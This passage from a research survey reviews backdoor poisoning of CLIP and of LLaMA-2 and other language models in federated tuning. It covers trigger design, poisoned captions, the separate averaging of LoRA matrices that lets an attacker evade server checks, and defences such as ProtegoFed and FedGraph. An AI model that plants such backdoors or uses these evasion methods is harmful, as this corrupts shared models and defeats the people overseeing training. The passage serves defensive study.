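L_class measures classification errors on clean images. L_repel is the average cosine similarity between the encoder's features with and without the new tokens, so lowering it pushes the features away from the originals. The encoder then keeps what helps it classify the clean images and tends to drop the rest, including its response to the trigger. Training 0.27% of CLIP's parameters on 16 images per class reduced the same BadCLIP attack's success rate on ImageNet from 99.8% to 2.8% and slightly raised clean accuracy. Ordinary visual prompts, trained without L_repel, did not give this protection.

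A federated server would struggle to use either method, because both need clean labelled images for the task. CoOp also needs sixteen images per class to learn a good prompt from scratch, so a server with that many could train its own prompt without the clients. The two methods may work with fewer images. CBPT still worked with one per class, and RVPT needed eight to bring the BadCLIP attack's success rate below 5%. But even one trusted image per class is more than most federations assume the server has.

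Honest clients could run the repair themselves, since they have labelled data. RVPT looks more suitable for clients whose data covers only a few classes. It worked about as well when its training data contained no images of the target class (3.4% ASR against BadCLIP), whereas CBPT needs images of the class it guesses. Neither paper tests the repair on clients' separate datasets.

Both methods would discard a poisoned text prompt, but an operator can also do that by going back to "a photo of a [class]". They may be useful because they could weaken the frozen encoder's response to a trigger, which no filter on prompts can do. CBPT already trains against noise fitted to the encoder, although that noise is much fainter than *ShadowFPT*'s patch. Zhang, He and colleagues state that RVPT is not designed for adversarial examples. In the BadCLIP test, its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs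 that are unusually hard for classifiers, fell from 30.8% to 16.8%.

The triggers in both studies were also set before the repair began and did not change afterwards. In a federation, a malicious client would receive the repaired prompt and could optimise its patch again. A fair test on shared prompts would have to let the attacker do this.

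## What a second modality and larger trainable parts change

Federated prompt tuning on CLIP differs from the older work on classifiers because the model handles both images and text, and the clients share only a few thousand parameters. None of the three CLIP studies varies one of these differences without the other, so their results can't show which matters more. Two neighbouring lines of research help separate their effects. One covers attacks on multimodal models in centralised training, which involves no averaging. The other covers attacks on federations that tune language models through millions of shared parameters.

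### Poisoned captions

CLIP-style models learn from images and captions gathered from the internet, where anyone can post both. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) measured how many poisoned pairs an attacker would need. They trained such models from scratch on 3 million captioned images. They planted a backdoor by putting a 16 × 16 pixel patch on different images and pairing each one with a caption that mentioned the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the model assigned images with the patch to the target class about half the time. With only three poisoned pairs, attempts to make the model misclassify one particular image succeeded 40% of the time.

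The second modality creates a problem for the attacker. An ordinary classifier can fit a mislabelled image only by changing how it treats the image. Contrastive training favours any change that brings an image and its caption together, so the model could move the caption's embedding instead of the image's, and the patch would then have no effect. Carlini and Terzis avoided this by pairing the patched images with many different captions, because moving the images is simpler than moving every caption. After training, two patched images had a typical cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images.

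Training a text prompt on a frozen CLIP changes only the text embeddings, which is the outcome Carlini and Terzis tried to prevent.

The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the data. With 300 of them, the attack worked about equally well on datasets of 50,000 and 3 million images. It also depended on the model's size. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did. But Carlini and Terzis trained all the weights of these models, so the result doesn't show that a small prompt on a large frozen model resists backdoors.

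Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP attack targets the encoders of OpenAI's pretrained CLIP. They first optimised a patch to bring triggered images close to captions about bananas, the target class, and to real photographs of bananas. They then fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 captioned images, of which they had poisoned 1,500 (0.3%). Because CLIP already associates the patch with bananas, the backdoor requires only small changes to the encoders, and later training on real bananas conflicts with it less. *ShadowFPT*, a later attack, prepared its patch in much the same way.

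The attack reached an ASR of 98.8% on ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. A plain fixed patch did almost as well, at 96.3%. When Liang and colleagues tried to repair the models with CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes them on clean pairs, the ASR fell to 17.1% for the fixed patch but only to 89.6% for the optimised one. Some of that remaining ASR may not come from a backdoor, since the optimised patch might also fool an unpoisoned CLIP, and their main results don't include that test. They describe the ideal trigger as one that would mislead the original model without any change to it.

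The backdoor also survived when a new classifier was trained with clean images on top of the frozen poisoned encoder. The ASR was 99.1%, compared with at most 0.2% for five other attacks. This suggests a risk for federated prompt tuning even without malicious clients. If the CLIP model that everyone downloads already contains such a backdoor, honest prompt tuning may leave it in place, and the server would have no poisoned prompt to find. A follow-up, *BadCLIP++* (2026), reports near-perfect ASR against nineteen defences, again with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

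### Two triggers, one of which does the work

When a model takes both an image and a text as input, the attacker can choose where to put the trigger. *BadCM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a single method that can hide it in the image, the text or both. Some attacks on such models use a "dual-key" backdoor, which is supposed to need both triggers at once, so people would be less likely to set it off by accident.

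Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found that a model backdoored with both an image trigger and a text trigger may ignore one of them. They studied InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits photographs from written instructions. The image trigger was a white box, a pair of glasses or a stop sign added to the photograph, and the text trigger was a word or phrase such as "latte coffee". When the triggers were present, the model was supposed to produce a fixed picture chosen by the attacker.

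To find out which trigger was responsible, they ran each poisoned model four times per example: without triggers, with the image trigger, with the text trigger, and with both. Each output got a score v, its similarity to the attacker's picture minus its similarity to the correct output, both measured with CLIP embeddings. The credit for the image trigger is its average effect with and without the text trigger:

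φ(image) = ½ [v(image) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(text)]

The formula for text is the same with the roles swapped. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. A second measure shows whether the triggers achieve more together than separately:

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none)

Suppose the scores are −0.50 with no trigger, −0.49 with the image trigger, 0.45 with the text trigger and 0.45 with both. The image trigger gets a credit of 0.005 and the text trigger 0.945, and the interaction is −0.01. The actual results look very similar. The table shows the models trained on data in which 5% of examples contained both triggers and none contained just one.

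| Image trigger and text trigger | Credit, image | Credit, text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box, "mignneko" | 0.005 | 0.953 | −0.009 |
| Glasses, "anonymous" | 0.106 | 0.891 | −0.219 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | 0.005 | 1.003 | −0.010 |

The text trigger alone was enough to set off the backdoor, although these models had not been trained on it without the image trigger. The pattern held in all 18 combinations of triggers, poisoning rates and poisoning methods, with a credit of at least 0.74 for the text trigger and at most 0.14 for the image trigger.

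Wang, Dai and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as redundancy or interference between the triggers. Their results suggest redundancy, since interference would have lowered the score. For the glasses, the two measures together imply that the image trigger raised the score by about 0.22 on its own and barely changed it when the text trigger was already present. Even the 0.22 may overstate the backdoor's effect, because these models normally reproduce the input photograph. A faithful copy of a face with added glasses is less similar to the correct output, which raises the score even without a backdoor.

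The image triggers could work alone, with an attack success rate between 61% and 78% when the poisoned examples contained only an image trigger, compared with 99.6% for text alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues suggest that the text trigger produces stronger and more consistent gradients, so the model learns mainly from it and little from the image trigger. They did not test this explanation directly.

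*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, found that text triggers usually overwhelm image triggers. With about 1% of the training data poisoned, a text trigger made the model LLaVA refuse to answer in 100% of cases. A small image patch never caused a refusal, but a pattern blended over the whole image did in 97.3% of cases.

Both studies use centralised training, and the attacks on shared CLIP prompts put their triggers only in images. In those federations the operator fixes the class names and users supply only images, so nobody can enter a text trigger when using the model. If a federation instead tuned a model to answer written questions about images, an attacker would probably choose a text trigger, and a detector that examines only image embeddings, like the one in *SABRE-FL*, would miss it.

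### Federations that combine several types of data

Very little research covers backdoors in federations whose clients train a model to combine modalities, such as readings from several kinds of sensor. In *Bad-MFL*, Lai, Wu and Lin propose an attack with a trigger in each of two modalities, reasoning that a model that checks whether its inputs agree may gradually unlearn a trigger that appears in only one. In the image-editing models, by contrast, one trigger was enough. Both could be right, because a model that compares its inputs may respond differently to a lone trigger than a model that follows the stronger input.

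Other work on these federations addresses different problems. *The Hidden Risk* (2026) studies privacy attacks in which someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Multimodal Federated Learning under Dual-Axis Modality Missingness* (2026) aims to keep predictions accurate when clients lack a modality for some or all of their samples.

An attacker could plausibly benefit when some clients lack a modality. Suppose 20 clients train a model on images and sound, but only five have sound data. If the server averages the sound encoder over those five, one malicious client among them supplies a fifth of the average instead of a twentieth. If the server averages over all 20 and counts a missing update as zero, the attacker's share stays at a twentieth, but only four honest clients can counteract its changes. An experiment to test this would have to vary how many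 clients hold each modality while keeping the number of attackers fixed.

### Sharing millions of parameters instead of thousands

Federations that tune language models usually share more than a prompt. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is small. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and r is 4, A and B together contain 8,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. One of the two starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. In federated instruction tuning, each client trains these matrices on examples of instructions and good answers, and the server averages them like any other update.

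For LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with about 6.7 billion weights, LoRA with a rank of 32 trains 16.8 million parameters. That is 0.25% of the model's size, but about 2,000 times as many parameters as in a 16-token CLIP prompt. LoRA's matrices are also inside the layers that process the input, so they can learn to respond to a trigger directly.

### When the poisoned data belong to honest clients

Organisations often train language models on conversations with users or on data from third parties, so an attacker may not need to control a client. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) simulated ten honest clients that unknowingly held poisoned examples. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a few rare letter combinations. The clients tuned two 7-billion-parameter models over 100 rounds, using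 rank-4 LoRA.

When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the ASR was between 93% and 99.5%. With 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%. Averaging doesn't dilute such a backdoor, because all the clients' updates push the model in the same direction.

Poisoned data was less effective when concentrated in a few clients. When one of the ten clients had 10% of its data poisoned, the ASR stayed below 1%. With four such clients, it exceeded 60%. The poisoned examples in those four clients made up 4% of all the training data, yet they produced a lower ASR than poisoning 2% of the data across all ten clients. An attacker who can place examples with many clients may therefore do better than one who takes over a few.

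Zhao, Hu and Liu also measured how much of the averaged update points in the backdoor's direction, which they estimated from the difference between affected and unaffected clients. This share rises quickly and peaks. It then declines because a model that has learned the backdoor makes few errors on triggered examples, so training on them changes it little. Late in training, affected clients send almost the same updates as clean ones. A filter that looks for differences between updates would therefore be most likely to detect affected clients in the early rounds.

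In their tests, Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept the ASR close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both defences failed once most clients did. This is a more limited failure than their abstract claims, where they call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

### ProtegoFed: removing the examples instead of the clients

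If every client has some poisoned data, excluding clients can't help. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, have the clients clean their own data before training starts. The method relies on the fact that poisoned examples all lead to the same answer, so the model learns from them in a different way than from varied clean ones. It works as follows:

1. Each client computes the gradient that each of its examples would produce in one LoRA matrix of the last layer. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves. Backdoor examples tend to differ from clean ones in the slow waves.
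2. The client groups its examples by these patterns and sends the server only the centre of the largest group.
3. The server groups the centres it has received, averages those in the largest group and sends the result back.
4. Each client adds this global centre to its own examples, groups them again and trains only on the group that contains the global centre.

The exchange with the server matters because a client with little data, or mostly poisoned data, can mistake the poisoned group for the clean one. GraCeFul, an earlier method, also groups examples by gradient. When ten clients each ran it alone on a set of web questions, it found only 49% of the poisoned examples in one test, and the ASR was still 86%.

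Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested ProtegoFed with 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned, on four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger. Without a defence, the ASR ranged from 21% to 99.9% across the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. ProtegoFed reduced it to zero in all of them. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean helped little. Against a trigger of rare letter combinations, they left the ASR above 74% on every dataset.

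ProtegoFed found at least 99.4% of the poisoned examples in 15 of the 16 combinations and 92% in the other. Judging by the reported scores, about a quarter of the examples it removed in that last case were clean. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly fell, and in nine combinations it was higher than without a defence.

The method depends on honest clients, because they do the filtering themselves. A malicious client could skip this step and train on any data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining their method with a filter on the server.

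### Averaging two matrices separately

LoRA also gives an attacker an opening that ordinary weights do not. To save effort, many systems average and check the A matrices separately from the B matrices, although only the product AB changes the model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) exploits this mismatch.

Suppose each matrix is a single number. One honest client sends A = 1 and B = 0.1, another sends A = 0.1 and B = 1, and the attacker sends A = 1 and B = 1. Neither of the attacker's numbers is larger than those the honest clients sent, but their product is 1, ten times the product from either honest client. Averaging A and B separately gives 0.7 for each, so the model changes by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Without the attacker, it would change by about 0.30.

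The real attack chooses matrices whose product moves the model towards the attacker's goal, while keeping each matrix statistically similar to the honest ones. The effect builds up over many rounds. In tests on several language models, the attack lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers, by up to 14.5% and greatly increased factual and grammatical errors, while the text remained fluent. Dong, Xu and colleagues measured degraded and biased text, not the response to a trigger. Their results therefore show that the attack can evade the server's checks, but not that it can plant a backdoor.

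A server could close this gap by checking each client's product, though this takes some extra computation. Prompts have a similar problem, because a server can't tell from a prompt's numbers alone what the text encoder will produce from them. But a server that has CLIP and the class names can, with little computation, work out the class vectors each submitted prompt would produce and compare those. The defences in the three CLIP studies examined either the prompt's own numbers or the images' embeddings.

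### FedGraph: suspicion of clients who agree

Most filters look for updates that stand out, but *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for updates that are too similar. The paper argues that honest clients who tune a language model on different texts send quite varied updates, whereas malicious clients send similar ones because they share a goal. FoolsGold makes the same assumption, but FedGraph uses it differently.

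The server builds a network of clients, connecting two if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many connections it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the others. It clusters the clients with HDBSCAN, using these three numbers instead of 16.8 million parameters, and excludes any client outside the majority group.

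The experiments used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and three language models. In the main detection test, the attackers wanted LLaMA-2 to give negative answers when its input contained a trigger.

| Defence | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates wrongly excluded | ASR across five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 15.9% | 49.5% | 49% to 88% |
| FreqFed | 23.3% | 51.7% | 53% to 94% |
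| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% | 0% |

FLAME and FreqFed excluded honest clients more often than malicious ones, which raised the attackers' share of the average. With plain averaging, the attack success rate was between 44% and 92%.

The detection rates come from this one task and model, though the abstract presents them as general results. The ASR also exceeded 10% in several other tests, although the abstract states that FedGraph consistently reduces it to below that level. For example, it was 18% and 15% for two attacks that made LLaMA-2 refuse to answer, and it stayed between 29% and 50% on a task with two labels. On the two-label task, however, the model gave the attacker's label about as often without the trigger, so the trigger had little effect.

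The evidence that FedGraph preserves ordinary performance is weak. Chen, Xu and colleagues report a perplexity of about 353 with FedGraph and 256,000 with plain averaging. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a model that guessed at random would score better than 256,000. Either training with plain averaging broke the model or the measurement was faulty, so we can learn little from the comparison about a working system.

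FedGraph's detection also weakened when clients' data differed most. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, it caught 85% of malicious updates, but only 56% for one of the five attacks. Detection also depends on attackers working together, because if honest updates are too varied to be connected, a single attacker will have no connections either, and the three numbers will be the same for every client. The approach is therefore more promising against the colluding clients in *BadPromptFL*, who train on nearly the same trigger, than against the lone attacker in *ShadowFPT*.

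### Whether fewer shared parameters make a difference

The best available comparison is between the experiments with fixed trigger words in *FedPrompt* and those by Zhao, Hu and Liu. Both had ten clients, one of which had poisoned data and sent unscaled updates in every round. *FedPrompt* shared about 16,000 parameters when it tuned BERT. A rank-4 adapter for LLaMA-2 has about 2 million if it covers the same layers as the adapter in *FedGraph*. The backdoor failed in both experiments. Averaging is a more likely reason than the number of shared parameters, since the malicious client's own prompt in *FedPrompt* did learn the backdoor.

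Sharing only a small set of trainable parameters therefore doesn't seem to make a backdoor much harder to plant. Where the parameters act in the model probably matters more than their number. Unlike LoRA matrices, a CLIP text prompt can't learn to respond to a trigger, but attackers have compensated by optimising the trigger.

Sharing only a small part of the model does not reliably make a backdoor easier to detect, either. FLAME missed most malicious updates when they covered 16.8 million LoRA parameters, which is consistent with the argument by Chen, Xu and colleagues that large updates are hard to inspect. But its results were mixed on CLIP prompts, which have only a few thousand parameters, so small updates can be hard to judge too.

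These comparisons mix different models, tasks and attacks, so they can't isolate the effect of the trainable part's size. A direct test would keep these fixed and change only the rank of the LoRA matrices, for example from 1 to 32, or only the length of the prompt. It would also need a model tuned without an attack at each size as a control.
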